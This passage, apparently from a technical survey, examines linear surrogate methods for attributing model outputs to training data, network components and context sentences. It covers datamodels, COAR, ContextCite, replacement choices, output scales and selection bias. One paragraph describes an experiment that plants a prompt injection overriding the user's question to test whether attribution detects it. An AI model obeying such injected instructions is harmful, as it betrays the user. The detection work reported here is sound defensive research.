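
With two units, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both the average of a unit's effect when the other unit is absent and its effect when the other is present. Marginal replacement gives sensor 1 a coefficient of 1 and sensor 2 a coefficient of 0. Conditional replacement gives sensor 1 (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and sensor 2 (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, although the model does not use sensor 2.

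Conditional replacement also creates an interaction between the sensors, although the model is linear. Removing sensor 1 alone lowers the output by 0.2 and removing sensor 2 alone has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 1. A linear surrogate can fit the marginal column exactly but not the conditional one. Correlations in the data can therefore cause a poor fit even when the model is additive.

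The argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. Suppose the two sensors always agree, and three models output x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂. The models give identical outputs on every real case. But when both readings are 1, marginal replacement assigns them coefficients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), because it feeds them pairs of readings that disagree. Conditional replacement assigns (0.5, 0.5) to all three. *shapr* favors conditional replacement, arguing that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

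That argument is persuasive for someone who wants to know how informative each reading is about the prediction, but it fails for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An auditor checking whether a lending model relies on a forbidden variable would be misled by a coefficient of 0.4 on a column that the model ignores. An engineer who expects sensor 2 to fail and send unrelated readings also needs the marginal answer, because the failure will produce the implausible combinations.

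Conditional replacement is also harder to do, because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. *shapr* describes software that either samples from an estimate of it or trains a second regression to predict the model's output from the features kept. Errors in that estimate carry over into the outputs the surrogate is fitted to, and using more masks won't remove them.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

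The objection about implausible combinations applies to most replacements. A classifier trained only on complete sentences may not respond sensibly to a sentence full of gaps. Its output may fall because an important word is missing or because the input is unlike the training data (*out of distribution*), and the regression attributes both effects to the missing words.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues (2021) considered five ways to hide a word from a text classifier: deleting it, blocking attention to it, replacing it with a mask token, replacing it with a vector of zeros, and averaging over words that a language model proposes for the gap. They also trained a second set of classifiers on both masked and complete text, so that inputs with gaps would resemble the training data. This lowered accuracy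 on complete text by about 0.7 percentage points, averaged over six datasets.

Classifiers trained on text with gaps responded differently to masked text than ordinary classifiers did. On 500 short film-review sentences, Hase and colleagues tried every permitted choice of words to remove, looking for the one that most reduced the probability of the classifier's original answer. Removing those words lowered the probability by an average of 56 percentage points for the ordinary classifiers and 49 for those trained on gaps. They also searched for the few words that best preserved the answer on their own. With only those words, the probability was on average 0.9 points higher than with the whole sentence for the ordinary classifiers, and 2.7 points lower for those trained on gaps.

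So two sets of classifiers with almost the same accuracy on complete text can respond differently to missing words, depending on whether they were trained on text with missing words. Some of the seven-point difference may reflect a real change in the model rather than the distortion, because this training could also have changed which words the classifiers rely on.

Training on masked inputs is one remedy, but it requires being able to retrain the model, and the surrogate then explains the new model instead of the original. Filling gaps with plausible words doesn't change the model, but Hase and colleagues found it more than ten times slower than the other replacements, even with only ten proposals per gap. It is also a form of conditional replacement and has the same drawback. If the word "York" is missing after "New", a good language model will usually put it back, so the classifier's output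 will barely change even if the classifier depends on that word.

The objection is much weaker when the model's input is still of a kind it would normally receive. A document with a few sentences missing resembles ordinary text, and a network retrained on fewer images still makes its predictions on intact images.

### Overwriting a component

A filter inside a network can't be left out without changing the network's shape, because later layers take its output as input. The experimenter can instead set its weights or activations to zero, replace its activations with their average over a dataset, add noise, or scale the activations down. If a filter's activation is usually close to 5, later layers rarely receive a zero from it. Replacing the activation with its average keeps it at its usual level and removes only the information in how it varies between inputs.

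Shah and colleagues aim only to predict the effect of zeroing a component, which they don't equate with removing it. That answers the out-of-distribution objection if the planned intervention is the same ablation. Their own method for editing models sets selected components to zero, so a surrogate fitted to zeroed components predicts the relevant effect. Someone who wants to know what a filter contributes to normal operation needs a further reason to think that zeroing it gives the answer.

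A second COAR experiment on a CIFAR-10 network tested how much the ablation method matters by multiplying the activations of ablated filters by 0.5 instead of setting their weights to zero. Scaling is a gentler change, and the network's margins stayed highly correlated with those of the intact network even when 30% of the filters were scaled. The surrogate's predictions had an average correlation above 0.75 with the actual outputs for most ablation fractions from 1% to 40%, compared with 0.74 for zeroing at 10%. The coefficients from the two methods had high cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align regardless of their size. Coefficients from scaling also predicted the outputs of networks with zeroed filters.

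Shah and colleagues conclude that the two ablations change outputs in a similar way. The test supports this for the relative importance of filters, but not for the size of their effects. If halving the activations had half the effect of zeroing them, every coefficient would halve, but the cosine similarity would still be 1 and the correlations would not change. Some agreement is also expected because scaling by 0.5 moves each activation halfway to zero. Replacing activations with their average, or with values from another input, would be a more demanding comparison because it moves them towards values other than zero.

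### Which number to record

The recorded output sets the scale on which effects are measured, and effects that add on one scale may not add on another. Ilyas and colleagues decided against the most obvious output for a classifier, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because it discards the network's confidence. For more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, the networks were either always right or always wrong. The output for such an image is constant, so every coefficient is zero, even though some training images may have brought the network much closer to a mistake than others. Least squares also isn't designed for outputs that take only two values.

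Probabilities vary continuously, but they must lie between 0 and 1, and a sum of coefficients can fall outside that range. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore convert the probability p of the response to log-odds, which can take any value. For the same reason, their attention-based method makes this conversion before measuring the linear correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the log-odds.

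Suppose that each of two sentences adds exactly 3 to the log-odds of an answer.

| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0.993 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | −1 | 0.269 |

On the log-odds scale, deleting either sentence lowers the output by 3 and deleting both lowers it by 6. On the probability scale, deleting either one lowers the output by 0.11, but deleting both lowers it by 0.72, well over the 0.22 that the separate effects add up to. This is because the probability starts close to 1 and is still high after the first deletion. A least-squares fit to the four probabilities gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.36 and predicts a probability of 1.12 for the intact context. The sentences don't interact on the log-odds scale, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from the choice of output.

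Log-odds are not always the better scale. If the four probabilities were 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the effects would add exactly as probabilities. On the log-odds scale, a sentence would add 1.79 on its own but 1.25 alongside the other. We can still expect log-odds to work better, because the last layer of a typical network adds up contributions to each logit and only then converts the logits to probabilities.

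The correct-class margin, which datamodels and COAR use, is closely related to log-odds. The margin is the log of the ratio between the correct class's probability and that of the most likely incorrect class, while log-odds use the total probability of all the incorrect classes instead. With ten classes, that total is at most nine times the probability of the most likely incorrect class, so the margin exceeds the log-odds by between 0 and ln 9 (about 2.2). The probability p of a response of many tokens is often tiny, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability.

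Ilyas and colleagues used a statistical test to help choose the margin as the output. They trained 200 networks on the same random subset of CIFAR-10 and checked, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs followed a normal distribution, as the textbook model of least squares assumes. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, the probability of the correct class or the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability). With margins, the test results were consistent with normality. They call this check a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. It examines only the noise between networks trained on the same images, so even perfectly normal margins would not show that the effects of removing images add up.

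The effects of removing units can also fail to add up for the margin even when they add up for every logit. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and two rival classes have logits of 4 and 3, which gives a margin of 1. One unit contributes 3 to the first rival's logit, and another contributes 3 to the second's. Removing only the first unit lowers the first rival's logit to 1, but the second rival, at 3, becomes the runner-up, so the margin rises only to 2. Removing only the second unit leaves the margin at 1. Removing both lowers the rivals' logits to 1 and 0 and raises the margin to 4, an increase of 3, although the separate effects sum to 1. When several labels can be correct at once, there is no single runner-up. For a network that reads chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues recorded the logit for an enlarged heart instead of a margin.

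With generated text, the experimenter must also decide which words to score and what to hold fixed. ContextCite scores the exact words of the original response, so the score can fall even when the model would have given the same answer in different words. It can also score a single statement, keeping the earlier part of the response fixed in the model's input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that first gives a man's year of birth as 1990 and then his age as 34. The year comes from the context, but deleting its source may barely affect the score for the age, because the year remains in the preceding sentence of the response. A near-zero coefficient would be correct for that output, but a reader could easily conclude that the age had no basis in the context.

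## How well linear surrogates predict random removals

To test a surrogate, the experimenter draws fresh masks from the distribution used in the fit, runs the model on each, and compares the outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The masks have to be fresh because a regression with thousands of coefficients can fit the noise in its own data. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks without the LASSO penalty had a larger error on fresh subsets than penalised datamodels fitted to 10,000.

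Predicting new random removals is a lenient test, because the new masks resemble those used to fit the surrogate. But a surrogate that fails this test is unlikely to be much use elsewhere. People usually care about removals they chose for a reason, which the next section covers.

### Measures of accuracy

Papers report the comparison in four ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

The *squared error* is the average of (g(z) − f(z))² over fresh masks. It is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. For a datamodel, part of the error comes from the randomness of training, which no function of the mask can predict. Write f̄(z) for the average output over many training runs with mask z. The noise in a fresh run is independent of the surrogate, so the error splits into two parts:

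$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-f)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-\bar f)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\bar f)^2\bigr].$$

Even a perfect surrogate's error cannot be lower than the last term. Ilyas and colleagues plot the error of their datamodels against this minimum, and the difference is the error due to the surrogate itself.

The *correlation within one example* is the Pearson correlation, across masks, between the predictions and outputs for a single image or response. Shah and colleagues calculate it for each test image and then average over images. The square of each correlation is the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain after the best possible rescaling. The rescaling matters because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

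Two sets of predictions can have the same correlation with the true output but very different errors, as in the earlier example of an output that needs all three of its units. With each unit kept with probability 1/2, the fitted coefficients are all 1/4 and the leave-one-out effects are all 1. Since one set is a multiple of the other, both give predictions that have a correlation of 0.65 with the true output. The mean squared error is 0.06 for the fitted surrogate and 0.88 for the leave-one-out effects, which predict an output of −2 instead of 0 when all three units are removed.

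The *pooled correlation* puts the pairs of predictions and outputs from many examples into one list and computes a single correlation.

The *linear datamodeling score* is a rank correlation within one example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it from work by Park and colleagues on training data. For each mask, they add up the scores of the sentences it keeps, then compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. This correlation depends only on order, so using log-odds instead of probabilities gives the same result. The score also works for methods that don't predict an output, such as attention weights, so it is convenient for comparing methods. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists it as one of two existing measures for context attribution. The other is the drop in log-probability when the top-scoring pieces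 of context are removed.

This test is hard to apply to some newer methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for a language model's representations and weights by a procedure that only compares the scores with one another, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect it. But that constant is added to a mask's sum once for every unit the mask keeps, so a linear datamodeling score would depend on an arbitrary constant unless all the masks kept the same number of units.

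### What pooling does to a correlation

Average outputs usually differ greatly between images, and a surrogate's intercept captures most of that difference without using the mask. The figures below are invented margins for two images under the same four masks.

| Mask | Image A, actual | Image A, predicted | Image B, actual | Image B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
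| 3 | 9 | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between predicted and actual margins is 0 within each image, but 0.96 when all eight pairs are pooled, because image A has higher margins than image B. Predicting 10 for every mask of image A and 0 for every mask of image B would raise the pooled correlation to 0.98.

For predictions from a least-squares fit with plenty of masks, the relation is

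$$r_{\text{pooled}}^2=\frac{B+R\,W}{B+W},$$

where B is the variance of the average outputs between examples, W is the average variance within an example, and R is the share of W that the surrogates explain. When B is much larger than W, the pooled correlation is close to 1 for any R.

### Datamodels in 2022

Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained ResNet-9 networks, which are small image classifiers, on random halves of the 50,000 training images. For each fresh subset, they trained 100 networks and averaged their margins on each test image. The datamodels' predictions correlated with these averages at above 0.99.

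Two features of the test raise the 0.99 figure. One is that outputs are averaged over networks trained on the same subset, which removes almost all of the training noise. Suppose the variance between those networks were four times the variance due to the choice of subset. A perfect surrogate would then have a correlation of only 0.45 with the outputs of single networks, but 0.98 with averages over 100. The averaging is reasonable, since a datamodel is meant to describe what a training procedure does on average. But the output of a single retrained network will probably be further from the prediction than the 0.99 figure would imply.

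The other feature is that the figure pools all the test images, some of which are easier to classify than others whichever half of the training data the classifier learns from. Much of the correlation probably comes from those differences. They can't explain all of it, because Ilyas and colleagues also plot three randomly chosen images separately, and the points for each one still lie along a line. They found the same pattern with satellite photographs, where a ResNet-18 trained on half the data classified only 26% of test images correctly, so the pattern doesn't depend on an accurate classifier. This is strong evidence that the linear form is useful for training data, but the 0.99 correlation doesn't measure accuracy for a typical image.

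### COAR in 2024

Shah and colleagues computed a correlation for each image and then averaged them, so differences between images don't raise their figures. They ablated parts of a single trained network, so there was no training noise. Any correlation below 1 is therefore due to the surrogate, either because components interact or because there were too few masks to estimate the coefficients accurately.

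The tests of COAR covered three image classifiers, each at the ablation fraction used in the fit. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,306 convolution filters as units and 10% of them ablated, the average correlation was 0.74. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 22,720 filters and 5% ablated, it was 0.65. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 82,944 rows of weight matrices as units and 5% ablated, COAR predicted the outputs much better than the alternative methods did.

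Squaring the average scores suggests that the surrogates explain roughly 55% of the variance in the ResNet-18's response to random ablation and 42% in the ResNet-50's, which leaves a large part unexplained. These estimates are somewhat low if scores vary between images. For comparison, a linear fit also scores 0.65 on the output that needs all three of its units, even though none of those units has any effect on its own.

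The figures of 0.99 for training images and 0.74 for filters don't show that training images combine more linearly than filters. Surrogates with a within-image correlation of 0.74 would reach a pooled correlation of 0.996 if the average margins of different images had fifty times the variance of the margins within an image.

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR, unchanged, to two language models. They tested GPT-2 on predicting the next token in TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, and Phi-2 on answering yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. They report that the coefficients predicted the effects of ablation in these models too. Both models were small by the standards of 2024, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

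### Why leave-one-out effects do worse

The leave-one-out effect is the obvious alternative to a fitted coefficient, because it directly measures how the output changes when one unit is removed. Adding up the effects of the removed units gives a prediction for any mask. For the ResNet-50, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the outputs, compared with 0.65 for COAR. The other three alternatives used gradients and did worse on this model. One multiplied the gradient for each component by the change that ablation would make to its weights, which approximates the leave-one-out effect without running the ablation. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapted integrated gradients to components, and their correlations were low for all three classifiers.

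These runs had no noise, so noise can't explain the low score. The number of runs doesn't explain it either, at least not entirely. Leave-one-out takes 22,721 runs for this network, while Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to 100,000 masks. But they report that COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer masks, and five times fewer is 20,000, slightly below what leave-one-out needs.

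The better explanation is that a filter's effect depends on which other filters are present. Ablating 5% of the ResNet-50 removes about 1,136 filters together, and a filter that is redundant in the intact network may become important once its duplicate is removed. Regression coefficients average a filter's effect over such ablations, whereas leave-one-out effects measure only the effect of removing it from the intact network.

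The comparison also favours regression by design. Given enough masks from the distribution used in the test, the least-squares fit correlates with the output at least as well as any other linear function of the mask. It is therefore not surprising that COAR came first, but the size of the gap is informative because both methods would have scored 1 if the filters had acted independently.

Someone who plans to delete a single paragraph still needs its leave-one-out effect, even if such effects predict the results of random masks poorly. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a language model are enough to approximate all of these effects at once, assuming the model's behaviour is stable.

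### ContextCite and its successors

For text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The tasks were answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require combining several documents, and summarising news stories, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The researchers split every response into sentences, fitted a surrogate for each sentence, and averaged the linear datamodeling scores.

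ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on every task with only 32 masks, and more masks could improve it. The alternatives were leave-one-out effects, average attention weights, the size of the gradient for each sentence of context, and the similarity in meaning between that sentence and the response. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also beat the alternatives in further tests on Mistral-7B and, in a smaller trial with 32 masks, on Llama-3-70B.

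For a long document, leave-one-out needs more than 32 runs and still predicts random deletions less well than ContextCite. But ContextCite's masks delete about half of the sentences, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one sentence from the intact context. Like COAR, ContextCite has an advantage because it is fitted to the same kind of masks that the test uses.

Coefficients for individual words were less accurate than those for sentences. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a passage, word-level ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, but all the linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. They also note that words may require more masks. Using too few would lower the score even if the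 effects were perfectly additive.

By 2025, fitted surrogates had become a reference point for methods that need less computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted separate surrogates to each response with 32 to 256 masks, and treated the ones fitted with many masks as a rough upper limit on how well their new method could do. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. For that last model, the units included sentences of its own reasoning, so researchers can examine which reasoning steps an answer depends on as well as which parts of the source document. These models are all small by 2026 standards, and good results on them don't show that the effects of deletion are equally additive in the largest systems.

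### Why a linear fit works at all

The best linear function found by least squares can still fit poorly. If the outputs for the 1,024 possible masks of ten units were independent random numbers, the best linear surrogate would on average explain only about 1% of their variance. The much better results above must therefore depend on some property of neural networks or of the masks. There are several possible explanations, but Ilyas and colleagues call the reason an open question and suggest that answering it may require a better understanding of how networks train.

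When there are many units, random masks of a given ablation fraction leave the model in similar states, and a curved function is nearly linear over a short range. Suppose an output is the square of the share of units kept. With 100 units, each kept with probability 1/2, the share is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the best linear surrogate explains 99.5% of the variance. But it predicts 0.75 for the intact input, where the true output is 1. High accuracy on random masks therefore doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere.

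This probably contributes to the results for training data and components, where there are thousands of units, but it is hard to test. Ilyas and colleagues point out that datamodel predictions also track the outputs for removals unlike those in the fit, which a purely local approximation doesn't guarantee. This observation doesn't rule the explanation out, because in the example of the squared share, the coefficients would also rank removals from the intact input correctly.

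Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the context sentences whose deletion changed the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to a statement by a factor of at least two. The number was often small, even in long contexts. When few sentences are relevant, there are few possible interactions between them, and in their example about Antarctica the two relevant sentences had nearly additive effects.

However, two units are enough for a strong interaction, so an output that depends on only a few units isn't necessarily linear. Having few relevant units does explain why LASSO can find the coefficients from so few masks. The count can also be too low, because deleting one sentence at a time can miss both copies of a fact that a document states twice.

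Linear surrogates may fit well because the output is measured in margins or log-odds, which are plausible scales for additive effects, but the evidence for this is indirect. Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels with Feldman and Zhang's differences of averages, which are based on whether the network was right. The differences of averages predicted outputs much worse on every measure. However, the two methods also differ in the number of networks trained and in the use of LASSO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale. A cleaner test would fit the same kind of surrogate to the same runs several times, changing only the recorded output.

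**Redundant information favours a linear fit.** If hundreds of training images each move a network's output slightly towards the right answer, about half of them, chosen at random, will always remain, and the output will respond only to small variations in their number. This is a case of the first explanation.

Redundancy between a few units has the opposite effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when several sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. They offer this as a hypothesis, but a simple calculation supports it. If an output is 1 when any of k units is present and 0 otherwise, and each unit is kept with probability 1/2, the best linear surrogate explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance.

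| Units that each suffice | Variance explained | Chance that a random mask removes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 43% | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 16% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,024 |

This failure is hard to notice in the last column, where the fact appears ten times. Almost every random mask leaves at least one copy, so removing the others hardly changes the output. If other sentences also affect the response, they will cause nearly all the variation, and the surrogate can score well without representing the redundancy at all.

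Cohen-Wang and colleagues sensibly advise users to hold back a few masks and check the linear datamodeling score before trusting the coefficients. If a fact appears twice, this check would often reveal the problem, since a quarter of the masks remove both copies. With ten copies, 32 held-back masks have about a 3% chance of including one that removes them all.

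## How well they predict deliberately chosen removals

People rarely remove units at random. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might delete the sentences with the largest coefficients to see whether the answer changes. An engineer correcting an image classifier might set to zero the filters whose coefficients suggest they cause the error. The surrogate's predictions for such removals may be worse than a test on random masks suggests, because the removals differ from the random masks used in the fit and because people choose the units using the same coefficients that predict the effect of removing them.

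Claims that a surrogate predicts deliberately chosen removals come in three strengths. The weakest is that removing the units with the largest coefficients has a large effect on the output. A stronger claim is that the effect has the predicted size. The strongest is that no other set of that size has a larger effect, or that no smaller set has the same effect. An experiment can support the weakest claim without testing the others.

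### Removals far outside the fit

For the main CIFAR-10 datamodels, every mask kept a random half of the 50,000 training images. On average, a mask kept about 100 images from any given group of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. Even among 300,000 masks, the lowest count would be around 68. Removing the whole group reduces the count to zero, which is 14 standard deviations below the average. It also leaves the other 49,800 images in place, although no mask in the fit kept more than 25,000. The prediction therefore extrapolates linearly far beyond the data used in the fit, and those data can't establish whether the true output stays linear there.

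How accurately a surrogate predicts a chosen removal depends on how the units interact. Suppose two training images together raise the margin by 1, but either one alone does nothing. If the surrogate is fitted with half the data removed at random, each image gets a coefficient of 1/2. Removing both images from the full training set lowers the margin by 1, as predicted, but removing only one also lowers it by 1, which is twice the predicted effect. If either image is enough on its own to raise the margin by 1, the coefficients are again 1/2. Removing both still lowers the margin by 1, as predicted, but removing only one has no effect. So when masks remove half the units, a pairwise interaction causes an error only if the chosen removal takes out one unit of the pair and keeps the other.

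Interactions among larger groups cause errors even when the whole group is removed. Suppose the margin is higher by 1 only when ten particular images are all present. Each image's coefficient is then 1/512, so the surrogate predicts that removing all ten lowers the margin by 0.02 instead of 1.

### Coefficients chosen for being large

Coefficients estimated from a limited number of runs contain random errors, and the largest are large partly because their errors happen to be positive. If 50,000 training images had no effect, and each estimated coefficient had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the 200 largest coefficients would average about 0.015. Their sum would predict that removing those images lowers the margin by about 3, when the true effect is zero.

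Real effects reduce this overestimation but don't eliminate it. If the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the true effect of the selected set is on average half the predicted effect. A LASSO penalty creates the opposite bias by shrinking large coefficients, so a datamodel's net bias could have either sign.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study the same bias in models used both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. In their simulation, no assignment of refugees to cities could do better than a random one, but a published method still estimated that its chosen assignment would raise employment by about 60%.

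One remedy is to use coefficients from half of the runs to choose the units and coefficients from the other half to predict the effect of removing them. This works if the predictions are unbiased. But Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail badly if the predictive model has the wrong form or if a penalty distorts its estimates, even when the model is accurate on held-out data. A linear surrogate for a neural network has the wrong form, and one fitted with LASSO also has the penalty.

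An experimenter with a trained model can ablate the chosen set and record the output, whereas someone assigning refugees can't observe what would have happened under a different assignment. Removing part of a prompt or a set of filters takes one forward pass. For a CIFAR-10 datamodel, training 20 networks without the chosen images would take roughly ten minutes on one A100, assuming that training time is proportional to the number of images. This measures the chosen set's effect directly, but it doesn't show whether another set would have had a larger effect.

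### Finding influential units

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the ranking of context sentences by deleting the k highest-scoring sentences, for k = 1, 3 and 5, and measuring how much the log-probability of the original statement fell. A drop of 3 makes the statement about 20 times less probable. They used the same tasks and models as in their test on random masks. When ContextCite used only 32 masks, deleting its top-ranked sentences lowered the log-probability at least as much as deleting those ranked highest by the alternative methods.

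At k = 1, ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out, which picks the sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop, though ContextCite uses fewer runs if the document is long. The measure depends only on which sentences each method ranks highest, so it doesn't test whether the predicted drops are accurate. It also doesn't compare the chosen sentences with the best possible set, and a context of 98 sentences has about 68 million sets of five to choose from.

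In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on a case where they knew the correct attribution in advance. They hid an instruction in the context that overrode the user's question, an attack called prompt injection. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. They also reversed the usual removal, keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and generating a new answer from them. This improved Llama-3-8B's answers on two question-answering datasets, so the low-scoring sentences were mostly unnecessary for those questions.

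For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues used COAR coefficients to decide which filters to ablate in order to change a model's behaviour. They fitted a surrogate for each of a few target images, whose outputs they wanted to change, and for some reference images, whose outputs they wanted to preserve. For each filter they then calculated

$$t=\frac{m_T-m_R}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_R^2/n_R}},$$

where m_T and s_T² are the mean and variance of its coefficients over the n_T target images, and m_R, s_R² and n_R are the same quantities for the reference images. Ablating the filters with the largest t should lower the target margins relative to the reference margins. Ablating those with the most negative t should raise them.

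| Aim of the edit | Filters ablated | Accuracy on the target images | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an ImageNet classifier forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Raise accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy not reduced |
| Raise accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy down by 5% |
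| Make a CIFAR-10 classifier ignore a blue square planted in its training images of airplanes | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | Accuracy without the square changed by at most 1% |

Shah and colleagues chose the filters for the Waterbirds and CelebA edits using only 20 training images from each group. They also found that they could correct every error the ImageNet classifier made on the validation set, using a separate edit for each image. The median loss of overall accuracy was no more than 0.2%.

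These edits are very different from the masks used in the fit. Each mask for the ImageNet classifier ablated 5% of its filters, so the chance that a given mask ablated all eight of the "chain-link fence" filters was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Almost certainly none of the 100,000 masks did, and every mask ablated more than a thousand other filters. The filters identified from the coefficients still had large and fairly specific effects.

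The results don't establish whether the coefficients were the right size, because accuracy depends on how many margins are above zero, while the coefficients are used to predict the margins themselves. The formula also doesn't specify how many filters to ablate. Shah and colleagues suggest choosing the number by cross-validation, which means trying several numbers and measuring the results. They think ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

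For training data, Ilyas and colleagues found that removing the images with the largest datamodel coefficients lowered the margin much more than removing the same number of images chosen by other methods. The other methods picked images that were similar to the test image in a network's internal representation, or that had high gradient-based scores. For half of the test images, giving wrong labels to 35 of the training images ranked highest by coefficient was enough to make the classifier fail.

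Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, applied the same idea to choosing training data for language models. They scored about 217 million passages of web text by their estimated effect on the loss for a target task, then trained a small model on the passages predicted to lower it most. On each of four tasks, the model did at least as well as models of the same size trained on random passages or on passages that resembled the task. Performance fell as they included lower-ranked passages, as expected if the ranking is informative. However, they estimated the coefficients with TRAK, a gradient-based method, so their result is evidence for ranking by additive scores, not for fitting those scores to random ablations.

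*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training-data attribution in language models, includes a retraining test with planted errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. The researchers removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered name and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the errors less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen the examples. This test also checks which examples a method ranks highest, not the size of the predicted change.

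### Predicting the size of the effect

Ilyas and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects of removing chosen sets of training images. They used 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 satellite photographs, and picked the sets in five ways:

- the largest datamodel coefficients
- the most negative datamodel coefficients
- the smallest distance from the test image in a network's internal representation
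- the highest scores from influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of each training example
- the highest scores from TracIn, another gradient-based method

The sets contained between 10 and 1,280 images. The removal of each set was tested by training up to 20 networks without those images and averaging their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite photographs.

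These correlations are pooled, so they are higher partly because the sets range from 10 images to 1,280 and include both sets expected to raise the margin and sets expected to lower it. The correlations were even higher within each of the five ways of choosing sets, so differences between those methods can't explain the result. But correlation ignores scale, so the experiment shows only that larger predicted effects go with proportionally larger actual ones, not that the predictions are the right size.

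The same data could show how much selecting large coefficients matters. Three of the five methods don't use the datamodel, so they don't tend to favour images whose coefficients are too high. If selection bias were strong, removing the images with the largest coefficients would have a smaller actual effect than removing other sets with the same predicted effect. The higher correlations within each method are consistent with such a difference but don't establish it.

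Ilyas and colleagues also looked for removals that would make the predictions fail. Removing up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, made the results more scattered, but the correlation stayed high. In another test, they removed a chosen group and trained on a random half of the remaining images. These training sets were about as large as those used to fit the datamodels and differed mainly in lacking the group. The datamodels predicted the effects of these removals too.

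A further test removed images whose coefficients were zero. Masks of one fixed size can't reveal a benefit that every training image shares, so images with zero coefficients might still have small effects that add up. Removing as many as 2,560 of them barely changed the margin, whereas a hidden benefit of 0.001 per image would have lowered it by about 2.6. For CIFAR-10, at least, this largely removes the worry that LASSO sets the coefficients at the wrong overall level.

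The datamodels may predict deliberately chosen removals well partly because of how people choose them. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest coefficients usually look like the test image. If similar images interact mostly with one another, removing them together means that both images in an interacting pair are either removed or kept. In that case, coefficients fitted at 50% ablation predict pairwise effects correctly. Testing this conjecture would require measuring the interactions.

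More recent work gives better evidence about size, though for random removals. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also predict with a sum of fixed coefficients, but each coefficient is the derivative of the output with respect to a training example's weight, calculated exactly by differentiating through the whole training process. They also fix the random initialisation and the order of the data, so that a retrained network differs from the original only because of the missing examples.

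When a random 1% of the training data was removed, the predicted losses had an average rank correlation with the actual losses of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The predictions also had the right scale without adjustment, so a linear formula can predict the size of an effect when the data is nearly complete. But a random 1% includes only about two of any 200 similar images, so the result doesn't show what would happen if all 200 were removed.

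Some researchers estimate the effect of removing a whole category without adding up individual effects. *GUDA* (2026) examines how an image generator's output depends on a class of training images or on an artistic style. It compares the full model with an approximation of one trained without that group. Unlearning produces this approximation by modifying the trained model to imitate the removal of data. This method doesn't require individual effects within the group to be additive, but each group needs its own modified model.

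### Finding the smallest set

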